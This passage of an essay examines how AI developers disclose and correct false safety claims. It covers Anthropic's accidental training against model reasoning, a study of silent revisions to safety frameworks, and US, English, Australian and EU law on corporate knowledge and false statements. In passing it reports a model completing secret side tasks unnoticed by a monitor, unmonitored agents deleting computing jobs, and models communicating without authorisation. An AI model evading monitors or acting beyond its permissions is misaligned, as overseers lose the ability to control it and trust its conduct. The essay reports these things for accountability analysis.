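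Anthropic did not know how much the fault had changed the model. In one test of whether a model can carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of attempts with long reasoning, compared with about zero for earlier models. Anthropic thought the fault might have contributed to the higher rate.

In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research counts this as one of three incidents. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the model's written reasoning.) The others were a much smaller error near the end of Opus 4.6's training and a misunderstanding over whether to shield Opus 4's reasoning at all. Redwood bases this history on Anthropic's own documents and concludes from the repetition that the company's processes are inadequate.

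Redwood's explanation of the cause is much less certain. In an appendix introduced as wild speculation, the author suggests that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was directly responsible for checking all of them. Large organisations are known to fail this way, but the explanation is an outsider's guess.

According to an estimate in the same appendix, someone could have found the fault in the earlier models in a few hours, for instance by inspecting 100 random examples of the scoring program's input. If 8% of episodes are faulty, 100 samples will almost certainly include a faulty one. But thezvi quotes figures from the August report in which Anthropic put the faulty share of its training episodes at 5.1% for Mythos Preview and only 0.2% for Opus 4.6. At 0.2%, 100 samples have an 18% chance of including a faulty episode, so the check would probably have missed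 the fault in Opus 4.6.

None of this clearly shows that an earlier published statement was false. In the February report, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 posed little risk of "contamination", in which training makes a model's test results unreliable. That judgement may still hold despite a fault in 0.2% of episodes, but Anthropic apparently made it without knowing the full extent of the problem. The April claim that the fault was "isolated" to three kinds of task is more doubtful. Anthropic wrote in August that it had found more such faults after believing it had removed almost all of them. If any of these affected Mythos Preview in other kinds of task, the April claim was wrong.

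### From typing errors to promises

Most published corrections are far smaller. The day after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed "model card" to "system card" on one page and fixed capitalization in the footnotes. Four days later it lowered the model's score on MMMU-Pro, a test with images, from 70.7% to 70.6%. The same list includes a change to its promise, from "all future models" to "all future frontier models". A reader skimming the list could miss this entry, the only one that affects what the company has to do. But the entry includes the old and new wording and the reason for the change, so anyone who notices it can judge it.

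In one changelog entry for the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic (2026) says it corrected the findings of Eleos AI Research, an outside evaluator, to match the latest version of Eleos's report. The entry identifies the sections but doesn't give the findings before or after the correction, so a reader needs an old copy of the card to see what changed.

Some entries described as clarifications narrow a claim considerably. Three days after publishing the Alignment Risk Update, Anthropic clarified that its red-teaming had covered one key component of a system for monitoring training, not the full system. Testing one component supports a weaker conclusion than testing the full system, even if every result in the original text was accurate.

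### Changes that developers do not mention

A changelog can also leave out a change altogether. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how often this happens when developers revise their safety frameworks. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and each developer's own account of its revisions. Seven developers had published at least two labelled versions. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, ranging from what a developer "must" do to what it "may" do.

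A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who had to act, how binding it was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a result. Zhu classed a material change as announced if someone who read only the developer's account would learn that the specific commitment had changed, and in which direction. A change was partially announced if the account mentioned the commitment, or its general class, without the direction or substance of the change. Zhu classed all other material changes as silent.

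With M material changes, of which P were partially announced and S were silent, there are two versions of the silent revision rate:

strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

Eight pairs came with the developer's account of its revisions. They contained 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partially announced and 118 silent. The strict rate, which counts both partially announced and silent changes, is 252/392, or 64%, and the lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 118/392, or 30%. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no such account, so they have no rate.

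| Developer and versions | Type of account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | List | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 67% | 42% |
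| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | List | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 71% | 25% |

The gap between the two rates matters because readers can learn very little from an accurate account. For example, Anthropic announced in May 2026 that it had revised its threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. thezvi considers the new threshold narrower. Readers could not tell this from the announcement, which would count as partial under Zhu's definition.

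Anthropic published a redline with that revision, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Zhu assigns redlined revisions a silent-change rate of zero and tested this on one of them, Anthropic's change from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline showed all five material changes, but on the strict reading the company's prose accounts did not disclose two of them. Anthropic has redlined five of its seven revisions, but not the complete rewrite of February 2026.

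Lists did somewhat better than prose, with strict rates of 61% and 70%, though eight pairs are too few to rule out chance. The number of separate changes a developer listed seemed to matter more than the length of the account. Longer accounts were not much more informative.

### Why weaker promises are harder to spot

Across all 12 pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. On the strict reading, 70% of these changes were silent, compared with 52% of those that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind, for instance, had a threshold for AI that speeds up research relative to 2020–2024, "e.g. 2x". It replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

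Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The first is structural secrecy, a term from Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. It describes what happens when work is so specialised that no one sees all of it. The people who write a changelog describe only the changes they know about. This would explain why so many accounts name a theme but not the individual commitments that changed under it. It also fits the classifier gap, if one team knew about the setting and another about the contractors.

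Decoupling occurs when an organisation separates the formal structure it shows the world from what it does. We would expect such an organisation to advertise new commitments and say less about the ones it loosens. Structural secrecy doesn't explain why an organisation would stay silent about weakened commitments more often than about other changes, so Zhu thinks decoupling better explains the difference between 70% and 52%.

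Zhu suggests that people who write changelogs may just be enthusiastic about the new measures. Weakenings may also tend to be smaller changes of wording, which any summary would leave out. Neither explanation requires deliberate concealment. The difference is also uncertain. A standard test puts the probability of its arising by chance at about 2%, but that test treats the changes as independent, and changes in the same revision share an announcement. The pattern did hold in seven of the eight pairs.

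The study's main weakness is that Zhu designed the rules, held the hypothesis and settled the disputed cases. The only other coders were Claude models, made by one of the companies under study. Two of them classified a sample of 50 commitments and often disagreed with Zhu on whether a change was announced or only partially announced. Their strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, against Zhu's 58%, so the broad finding held. They agreed much more closely on which changes were completely silent, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64% figure.

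The rates also depend on the unit of counting. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. No comparable figure exists for other industries, so nobody can say whether AI developers are unusually bad at this. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction, which would go further than current laws on publishing revisions.

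### How to correct a claim

Developers must first notice an error, and this has depended too much on luck. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic staff learned about some unmonitored AI agents at the company only because the agents had deleted a large number of computing jobs. An outside tip led Anthropic to contractors who had used a stolen key to access Mythos Preview. A developer could test its filters by regularly sending, through every product and platform, a harmless message that should trigger them, then confirming that the filters blocked and logged it. It should also investigate any platform where the filters never trigger, especially one that many red-teamers use.

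Once someone finds a false claim, the developer has to trace every other claim that relied on it. A claim register would make this quick. Without one, staff have to search system cards, risk reports, contracts and answers to regulators for anything that assumes the filters were running.

The developer should restate each claim as it should have read on the original date, and say whether any conclusion changes. It should also publish when the fault began, when someone noticed it, when staff fixed it and when the correction appeared. The developer must keep the old version available. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without a new address or version label, two of them with material changes. Anthropic has also withdrawn three earlier versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, so outsiders cannot check the framework's changelog against them.

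The explanation should cover the cause and what the investigation could not rule out. Finally, the developer should notify the people who relied on the claim, such as customers, regulators and outside reviewers, and put a notice on the original document. A reader of the February report should not have to discover the correction in section 4 of a 186-page successor. A notice for the classifier gap might read:

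> **Correction to our February 2026 risk report.** We said that our filters monitor conversations in real time and that we vet users who are exempt. Neither was true of contractors on our human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. We have raised our February rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons from very low to low. We found no clear misuse, but we read only a sample of the red-teaming transcripts. We are checking our system cards for related errors.

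A developer may have to delay such a notice while a gap is open, to avoid alerting attackers to it. Anthropic's gap closed in April. If the company understood the problem by then, it had little reason to leave the February report uncorrected until August.

### Whether honesty is punished

A company that follows this procedure will regularly publish embarrassing facts about itself. Suppose two developers each make ten serious errors in a year, and one discloses eight while the other discloses one. Anyone who judges them by the number of disclosed errors will conclude that the second company is safer, and the first will learn to disclose fewer errors.

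A developer may reasonably worry that disclosing problems will bring it more criticism than its rivals face. The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, and Anthropic's disclosures brought it months of bad headlines. Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to the company about the incidents in its cybersecurity tests, then wrote again because its reply had left questions unanswered. But one developer's disclosures can also expose its competitors to harder questions. Casar's second letter drew on a report by OpenAI, which acknowledged that in late May one of its teams had observed unauthorised communication by its models, but that nobody had escalated its significance. Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic, or at the testing company Irregular, had seen similar warning signs before July 23.

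Critics have often given Anthropic credit. Redwood thanked the company for reporting the exposed reasoning and urged it to continue. After the August report, thezvi was slightly more confident in Anthropic, provided the report had not left out the worst.

Credit for disclosing an error should not excuse the error, and it should shrink if a company keeps disclosing the same one. Regulators, journalists and customers can reduce the advantage of staying silent by asking every other developer about each disclosed failure. After the August disclosure, the obvious questions were whether other developers' filters run on contractors' conversations and when someone last checked.

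## Establishing what the company knew

When a safety claim turns out to be false, the company's legal position often depends on what it knew when it published the claim. Some laws don't require proof of knowledge, but fraud law does. In an American securities fraud case, investors must show scienter, meaning that whoever made the statement knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

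Suppose a system card says "Our filters screen all chats." An engineer knows that the filters are off on one platform but has never seen the card. The drafter copied the sentence from last year's card without asking anyone, and the executive who approved the card believed it. When the truth comes out, the developer's shares fall and investors sue. It would be clear what the company knew if one person had done all three jobs, but here the drafter and the executive made the statement without knowing it was false, and the engineer who knew the truth told the public nothing.

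Judges decide what a company knew by applying rules about which employees' knowledge counts as the company's. They have to rule on the case in front of them, even if philosophers still disagree about what a group believes.

### When one employee commits the whole fraud

Under vicarious liability, an employer answers for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their jobs. If the drafter had known about the platform and written the sentence anyway to get the model released, the company would be liable for the drafter's fraud. In the example, the drafter was probably careless, and the company answers for that too, but no employee committed fraud.

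The employee must also have been trying to help the company. Judge Posner (2008), in *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Inc.*, considers an embezzler who hides the theft, knowing that this will make the company overstate its assets. The company is not guilty of fraud, because the embezzler was not acting on its behalf. By the same reasoning, the company would probably not be guilty if an engineer, only to hide a personal mistake, falsely told the drafter that the filters were on. If the engineer lied to speed up a profitable release, the company might be liable even if nobody more senior knew. Posner reads an earlier case as implying this but does not decide the point.

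### Adding up what employees know

Under the doctrine of collective knowledge, a company knows everything its employees learn at work, even if no one person knows all of it. In the best-known case, James McDonough, a customer of the Bank of New England, withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984. Each time, he handed a teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000, but the bank did not report these. It was convicted on 31 counts, although McDonough and two head tellers were acquitted.

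In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), Judge Bownes upheld on appeal a jury instruction that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, the bank knew all of it. The bank had complained that this punished it for poor internal communication. Bownes held that large companies, which divide knowledge among their staff, cannot plead innocence on the grounds that nobody combined it.

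On this approach, the developer knew that the filters were off on one platform and that its card said they screened all chats. But in the bank's case, the prosecution also had to show that the bank broke the law wilfully, and the jury could not find wilfulness by combining employees' innocent intentions. It had to find either that an employee wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank showed "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties, and there was evidence of both. A former teller testified that one head teller deliberately did not report a withdrawal because McDonough was "a good customer". The case is therefore weaker support than people often assume for convicting a company when every employee was innocent.

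To judge indifference, the jury could look at how the bank had informed its employees of the law, checked that they complied and responded to warnings. It could also consider that the bank learned in August 1984 that investigators were looking into the withdrawals, but filed no reports on them until May 1985, after a subpoena. A developer that leaves a false sentence on its website for months after learning about the unfiltered platform could create similar evidence against itself.

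### Whose knowledge counts in securities fraud

Judges in securities cases have been much less willing to add up what employees know. Posner imagines a clerk who accidentally overstates a company's earnings and a chief executive who repeats the figure in good faith. Even if the executive was careless, the company has not committed fraud, because holding otherwise would "attribute to a corporation a state of mind that none of its employees had".

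Courts look instead at the people connected with the statement. Posner quotes an earlier decision that counts the knowledge of anyone who made, ordered or approved it, or who supplied information or wording for it. Judge Shalina Kumar (2025), in *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, a case about driverless taxis, applies a longer list from another appeals court that includes people who reviewed the statement beforehand and senior managers who tolerated it afterwards. The engineer is on neither list, but the engineer's knowledge might count under the longer one if they had reviewed the draft, read the sentence and said nothing.

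Investors do not always have to identify the person who knew a statement was false. Posner gives the example of General Motors announcing sales of one million SUVs in a year when it sold none. A court could infer that the company knew, because the officials who approved such a dramatic announcement would have known enough about the business to see that it was false. The court would be inferring that at least one responsible person knew the whole truth, rather than combining what different people each partly knew.

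Tellabs, the company in the actual case, made equipment for fibre-optic networks. Investors alleged that it had boasted of strong demand for its two most important products while the market for one was collapsing and it had shipped none of the other. Posner found it very hard to believe that no senior person involved in those statements knew they were false. A developer whose filters were off for every customer would be in a similar position. If the filters were off only on one platform used by a few contractors, the case would be closer to the clerk's mistake, unless someone had warned the executive about it.

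At the start of a case, the inference that the company knew must be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. Investors usually have to meet this test before they can demand internal documents, so the developer's secrecy can protect it. But blaming a junior employee does not always work. Mondaq's *Middle District of Florida Denies Motion to Dismiss Putative Securities Class Action* describes a suit in which a maker of autonomous vehicle technology argued that a junior employee might have chosen a misleading image without consulting anyone. The court let the suit continue because the allegations suggested that the chief executive knew, or should have known, that the image was misleading.

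A 1995 law makes a listed company's predictions harder for investors to challenge than its descriptions of the present. To show that a prediction was fraudulent, investors must show that the company actually knew it was false, and recklessness is not enough. When Tellabs said that sales of a product were "still going strong", it was describing current sales as well as predicting future ones, and the law did not protect the description. Similarly, a developer that writes "our filters screen all chats and always will" gets no extra protection for the claim that its filters screen all chats now.

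### Who made the statement

A person or company can help write a false statement without legally being its maker. In *Janus Capital Group, Inc. v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court considered mutual fund prospectuses that a separate management company had helped prepare. It held, by five votes to four, that the maker of a statement is whoever has "ultimate authority" over its content and whether to publish it. The management company, like a speechwriter, lacked that authority, so investors could not sue it for making the statements.

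In the example, the developer made the statement, and perhaps the executive did too, if the executive's approval was final, but the drafter and the engineer did not. The Court added that naming one party as the source is strong evidence that only that party made the statement, which applies to a system card that carries only the company's name. It also held that hosting a document on a website does not make it the host's own statement, so a developer that posts an outside evaluator's report has not necessarily made the evaluator's claims.

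Justice Stephen Breyer objected in dissent that guilty managers could write a false prospectus and fool an innocent board, and apparently nobody would then have "made" a knowingly false statement. This problem is less serious inside a single developer. If the drafter knew about the platform and deceived the executive, the company still made the statement, and the drafter's knowledge counts because the drafter prepared the statement.

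But a developer often consists of several legal entities. In *Janus*, the majority treated the fund and its management company as separate even though all the fund's officers were also officers of the management company. If a dishonest drafter worked for one entity and another published the card, investors might have nobody to sue for making a knowingly false statement. The SEC can pursue people who assist a fraud even when investors cannot. The Supreme Court also gave investors more people to sue in *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), when it held that people who knowingly send out someone else's false statement to deceive investors can be liable themselves.

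Many courts once presumed that documents such as annual reports and press releases were the collective work of the officers who ran the company from day to day. This helped investors, who rarely know who wrote what. The presumption would link the executive and other senior officers to the system card, though it would not show that any of them knew about the platform. Posner's court rejected it because Congress had required investors to give specific reasons for thinking that a defendant knew, and other appeals courts agreed. *Janus* weakened it further by attributing each statement to whoever controlled it. Some trial courts, notably in New York, have continued to use it.

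### Claims that begin with "we believe"

A cautious drafter might write, "We believe our filters screen all chats." The US Supreme Court considered this kind of wording in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing home residents, had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. The US government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers.

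The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it is wrong. It can still mislead investors if the company omits facts about how it formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. For example, a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful may mislead investors if it never consulted a lawyer. It does not mislead them merely by omitting one junior lawyer's doubts when six senior colleagues approved.

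The executive believed that the filters screened all chats, so the cautious version would not be false, but it could easily mislead readers, who would expect someone to have asked the engineers. Counting opinions is less useful here than in the example with the lawyers. If six engineers who had never worked on the platform thought the filters were on, but the engineer who ran it knew they were off, the company could not safely rely on the six.

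Risk reports also often contain opinions that include factual claims, which the Court discussed too. "We believe the risk is low because our filters screen all chats" makes a factual claim about the filters, and adding "we believe" does not protect that claim.

*Omnicare* concerned registration statements, which companies file before selling securities to the public. The law on those statements does not require proof of intent. A system card is not a registration statement, although a company might repeat the card's claims in one. Lower courts also use *Omnicare*'s reasoning to decide whether an opinion is misleading in ordinary fraud cases, but investors in those cases must also prove scienter.

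### England and Australia

Under the identification doctrine, English criminal law traditionally looked for a company's "directing mind and will", usually its board and most senior executives. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a shop had advertised washing powder at a reduced price but had only full-price packets on the shelf. The House of Lords held that the shop's manager, who had failed to notice, did not count as the company, so Tesco could blame the manager and escape conviction. The larger the company, the fewer of its decisions are likely to involve anyone who counts as its directing mind.

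The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 widened the group of people whose state of mind can count as the company's, but it did not combine what different people knew. If a senior manager commits fraud or certain other economic crimes while acting within their authority, the company is guilty too. Senior managers include people with a significant role in running a substantial part of the business, so the executive who approved the card would probably qualify. But the executive has to have committed the crime, and an honest mistake is not a crime of this kind. A separate offence of failing to prevent fraud, in force since September 2025, does not require anyone senior to have known, but someone still has to have committed a fraud.

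English judges have been just as reluctant to combine different people's states of mind in civil cases. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), the owner of a bungalow knew it had serious defects, and an estate agent who didn't know praised it to the buyers. The buyers sued for fraud and lost, because neither the owner nor the agent had been dishonest. The engineer who knew of a problem and the drafter who didn't are in much the same position.

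The Australian legal scholar Elise Bant argues that a company shows what it intends through the systems it adopts and keeps, so a court does not need to find a guilty individual. She calls this systems intentionality. Members of Australia's High Court discussed the idea favourably in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), which concerned a college that had removed two checks protecting students from misconduct by its recruiters. The college's enrolment system, and its decision to keep using it, were important evidence of what the college was willing to let happen.

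A court using Bant's approach would ask how the developer normally produces system cards. If staff routinely copy old claims without checking them, and managers keep the practice after it has caused errors, the company can hardly call the next false claim an accident. A single slip in a careful process could more plausibly be one. The approach resembles the reasoning about "flagrant organizational indifference" in the bank case, but it can also be used to work out what a company intended. Its weakness is that a bad system may result from incompetence rather than an intention to mislead.

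| Rule | Result in the example | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | No fraud, only carelessness | The drafter or the executive knew |
| Collective knowledge | The company knew the facts but did not necessarily act wilfully | Managers were flagrantly indifferent to whether the claim was true |
| Scienter in securities fraud | Probably none | The executive ignored warnings, or the gap was too large for senior staff to miss |
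| *Janus* | The company made the statement, and perhaps the executive did too | A separate company had the final say |
| Presumption about company publications | Links senior officers to the card, where courts still accept it | Evidence that a particular officer knew |
| *Omnicare* | No protection, because the sentence is a flat statement of fact | The card says "we believe", which may still mislead if nobody checked |
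| English identification doctrine | No guilty mind | A director or top executive knew and was dishonest |
| English 2023 reform | No guilty mind | A senior manager knew and was dishonest |
| Systems intentionality | Depends on how the company produces its cards | Managers kept a process they knew produced false claims |

### What the Cruise records revealed

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis. In October 2023, another car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Investors sued GM, Cruise and several executives. Law360's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026) treats the March 28, 2025 ruling in which Judge Kumar let part of the suit continue as one of three that preview how courts will assess companies' claims about AI. Kumar was deciding only whether the allegations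 would support a case if they were true, so the ruling did not establish that anyone had committed fraud.

Executives had called the cars "Level 4", a term from an engineering standard. A Level 4 car must do all the driving in the conditions it is designed for, and bring itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong. Investors alleged that remote staff directed the cars 2–4% of the time and that cars often got stranded in traffic. Kumar held that this plausibly made "Level 4" false, but not "fully driverless", because the companies had consistently explained that the phrase meant no driver in the car. AI developers also use defined terms. If a developer says it released a model under its AI Safety Level 3 standard, a court can compare the model's safeguards with the text of the standard.

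Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, and its chief operating officer allegedly received monthly reports on how often remote staff intervened, and were briefed on the most serious safety risks. Kumar found that these allegations supported an inference that both men were at least reckless, and attributed their state of mind to Cruise. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, chaired Cruise's board and received quarterly reports on the technology. This did not support the same inference about her, because nothing showed that she had learned the particular facts that made "Level 4" false.

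After the accident, Cruise told reporters that the taxi had stopped on impact and did not mention the dragging. According to a law firm's investigation, Vogt had insisted that nothing go out without his sign-off. Kumar treated this as evidence that Vogt, who already knew about the dragging, had directed the misleading statements. A sign-off that helps readers identify who is responsible for a document can also help investors prove what that person knew.

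Cruise argued that its statements to reporters had nothing to do with trading in GM's shares. Kumar disagreed because analysts would have considered widely read statements about the core of Cruise's business. A system card could affect investors in the same way.

*New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026), by three lawyers at Cooley, treats records made for regulators as central to the ruling. It says the court compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record and found gaps large enough to support claims that the statements were false and that Cruise knew it. The ruling relies more on internal reports and the law firm's investigation of Cruise. Cruise's dealings with regulators were part of the evidence, since it had told some of them the truth and withheld the full video from others.

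The lawyers' broader point is still sound. Suppose the developer in the example reports to a regulator on June 1 that its filters are off on one platform, then publishes the card on June 10. The report is strong evidence that the sentence was false, and it makes it much harder to believe that nobody senior knew, especially if the executive saw the report. Such records will become more common. Pao and colleagues note that New York's RAISE Act will require developers to send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, normally every three months. Investors might see these summaries only during a lawsuit, but the company cannot rewrite them afterwards.

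In February 2026, Kumar dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its executives, which concerned statements that Cruise was ready to make money from its taxis. Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026) reports that GM and its executives had not made those statements. Paul, Weiss' *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), an announcement by GM's lawyers, explains that the investors had conceded that each defendant was responsible only for its own statements. The dismissal did not cover Cruise or its former executives.

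### Sending internal warnings to the board

According to Pao and colleagues, a Connecticut law, S.B. 5, requires large developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of all anonymised internal reports of catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 has a similar rule. These summaries make it harder for leaders to say that nobody told them about a risk. If a developer later plays down a risk in public, investors could use the summaries to argue that its leaders knew it was more serious.

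In the example, the engineer might report that the filters for biological weapons are off on one platform. If the executive receives a summary of the report in April and approves the card in May, they either knew the sentence was false or ignored a clear warning.

The rule's effect will depend on how detailed the summaries are. From "Staff raised one concern about safeguards," the executive would learn about as much as Barra learned from her general updates. A company that removes too much identifying detail to protect the engineer's anonymity may also remove the name of the platform. An engineer's report in early April might not reach the executive until July, after the card is out. The engineer may also not report the gap at all if they don't think of it as a catastrophic risk.

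### Whether ignorance pays

The securities cases seem to reward a company for keeping the people who write its public statements apart from the engineers who could correct them. Suppose two developers publish the same false sentence. The first sends every draft to the engineers who run its systems, and one of them skimmed this draft and said nothing, so investors can argue that a reviewer knew it was false. The second sends drafts to nobody, and nobody connected with the statement knew it was false, so the less careful company has the better defence.

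A developer that checks its safety claims will publish far fewer false ones than a developer that does not. If its engineers catch nine errors in ten, it publishes one false claim for every ten the other company publishes. Ignorance therefore reduces the number of cases a company can expect to lose only if it makes each case less than a tenth as likely to succeed. It also does nothing to prevent the harm, and it is no defence under laws that do not require proof of knowledge.

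The law usually treats deliberate ignorance as recklessness. Posner writes that people who know facts that put them on notice of a risk cannot ignore those facts and then plead ignorance. An executive who refuses to open the engineer's email is no better off than one who reads it. But recklessness means an extreme departure from ordinary care, and Kumar quotes an earlier decision under which it typically takes "multiple, obvious red flags". A drafter who copies one old sentence without asking is probably just careless. The same conduct would look much worse if the company had published a false description of its filters the year before.

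A company can also arrange its work so that no red flags reach the people who write and approve its claims. Duties to inquire deal with this better than a recklessness standard does, because they make the failure to ask itself a breach. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, makes executives responsible for controls that bring them important information. Under Connecticut's rule, they receive warnings whether or not they ask. *Omnicare* similarly lets investors challenge a statement of opinion if the company said "we believe" without making the inquiry they would expect.

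The alternative is to treat everything any employee knows as the company's knowledge, in fraud cases too. That would remove the advantage of keeping drafters and engineers apart, but it would also treat honest mistakes as fraud, because in a company with thousands of employees, somebody will nearly always know a fact that contradicts a published sentence. It seems fairer to require companies to check their claims with the people who run their systems and keep a record of the answers. If the drafter had asked the engineer, the card would probably have been right. If the company had published the sentence anyway, the record of the engineer's reply would have shown what the company knew.

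## Holding the company to account after publication

An AI company might publish the claim "Our filters screen all chats" even though one of its engineers knows that the filters are off on one platform. Investors would struggle to prove fraud if the executive who approved the claim believed it. A state's attorney general, who can sue on behalf of the public, would have an easier case because some AI laws and many older consumer-protection laws penalise false statements without proof that anyone lied.

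### What California forbids

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A "large" frontier developer, which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, also must not mislead people about whether it follows its own safety framework.

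The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to give expert-level help with a biological or similar weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escape control. A false statement about filters for biological weapons could therefore break the law. The wrong health-test scores in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card almost certainly did not, and a false assurance that a chatbot is suitable for teenagers probably would not either.

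Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but does not face this fine.

An earlier version of the bill was much tougher. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and added an exception for good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances.

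### How good faith brings back the question of knowledge

A developer that knew its statement was false cannot claim good faith, so investigators still have a reason to find out who knew what. The good-faith exception also requires the developer to have been reasonable, which makes it much narrower than the defence of honest belief in a fraud case. The exception would probably apply if the executive asked the engineer in charge and got a convincing but wrong answer, but probably not if nobody asked.

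SB 53 does not specify whose good faith counts when many people produce a statement. Suppose the drafter and the executive were honest, but a reviewer knew the statement was false and stayed silent. A court might have to decide whether to attribute the reviewer's knowledge to the company, as it would in a fraud case. It could avoid that question if it found the statement unreasonable anyway, for instance because the company had never checked it against its own records.

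Anthropic published its inaccurate description of its classifiers in February 2026, after the law took effect, and the description concerned safeguards against biological weapons. The company later admitted that it had overlooked its human feedback platforms, which supports the view that it acted in good faith but also suggests that its inquiries were incomplete. A court would have to decide whether those inquiries were reasonable and whether the error was material.

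SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements. The law separately penalises a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework, with no such exception. A developer that honestly misreads its own promise might therefore escape a penalty for saying it had kept the promise, but still be penalised for breaking it.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Pao and colleagues write that developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The law forbids materially false or misleading content in these reports and in the confidential risk summaries that developers send to the state. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul's office gave a maximum of $3 million for later violations when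 it announced the law in December 2025.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require such audits. An audit could uncover a false description of the filters even if no employee or watchdog had complained about it.

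The Next Web reported that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. The fines depend on the size of the company. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, a fine requires an intentional or negligent breach. Giving the Commission misleading information in response to a request can count as one, so repeating a false sentence from a system card in an answer to the Commission could be riskier than publishing it.

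| Law | Whom it can fine | Who enforces it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The state's Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The state's attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose AI models | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

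### Employees who report a false claim

Sometimes only an employee knows that a claim is false. SB 53 protects staff who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. If they have reasonable cause to believe there is a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, their employer may not stop them from reporting it or retaliate if they do. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague covered by the same rules who has the power to investigate or correct the problem, but not reports to journalists.

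The engineer who knows about the unfiltered platform would need only reasonable cause to believe that the developer had made a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, since such a statement is itself a violation. The engineer would not need to show that anyone was in danger. If the developer then fired the engineer, the engineer would have to show that the report was probably a contributing factor. The developer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the engineer anyway.

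Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. A report could lead to a correction without a lawsuit if it reaches someone with authority over the card.

Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections before passing the bill, so it would not have protected the contractors on Anthropic's unfiltered platforms if they had reported the gap. It may also not cover a communications employee who edits a system card, but California's general whistleblower law still protects employees outside the safety teams who report violations of SB 53.

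### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

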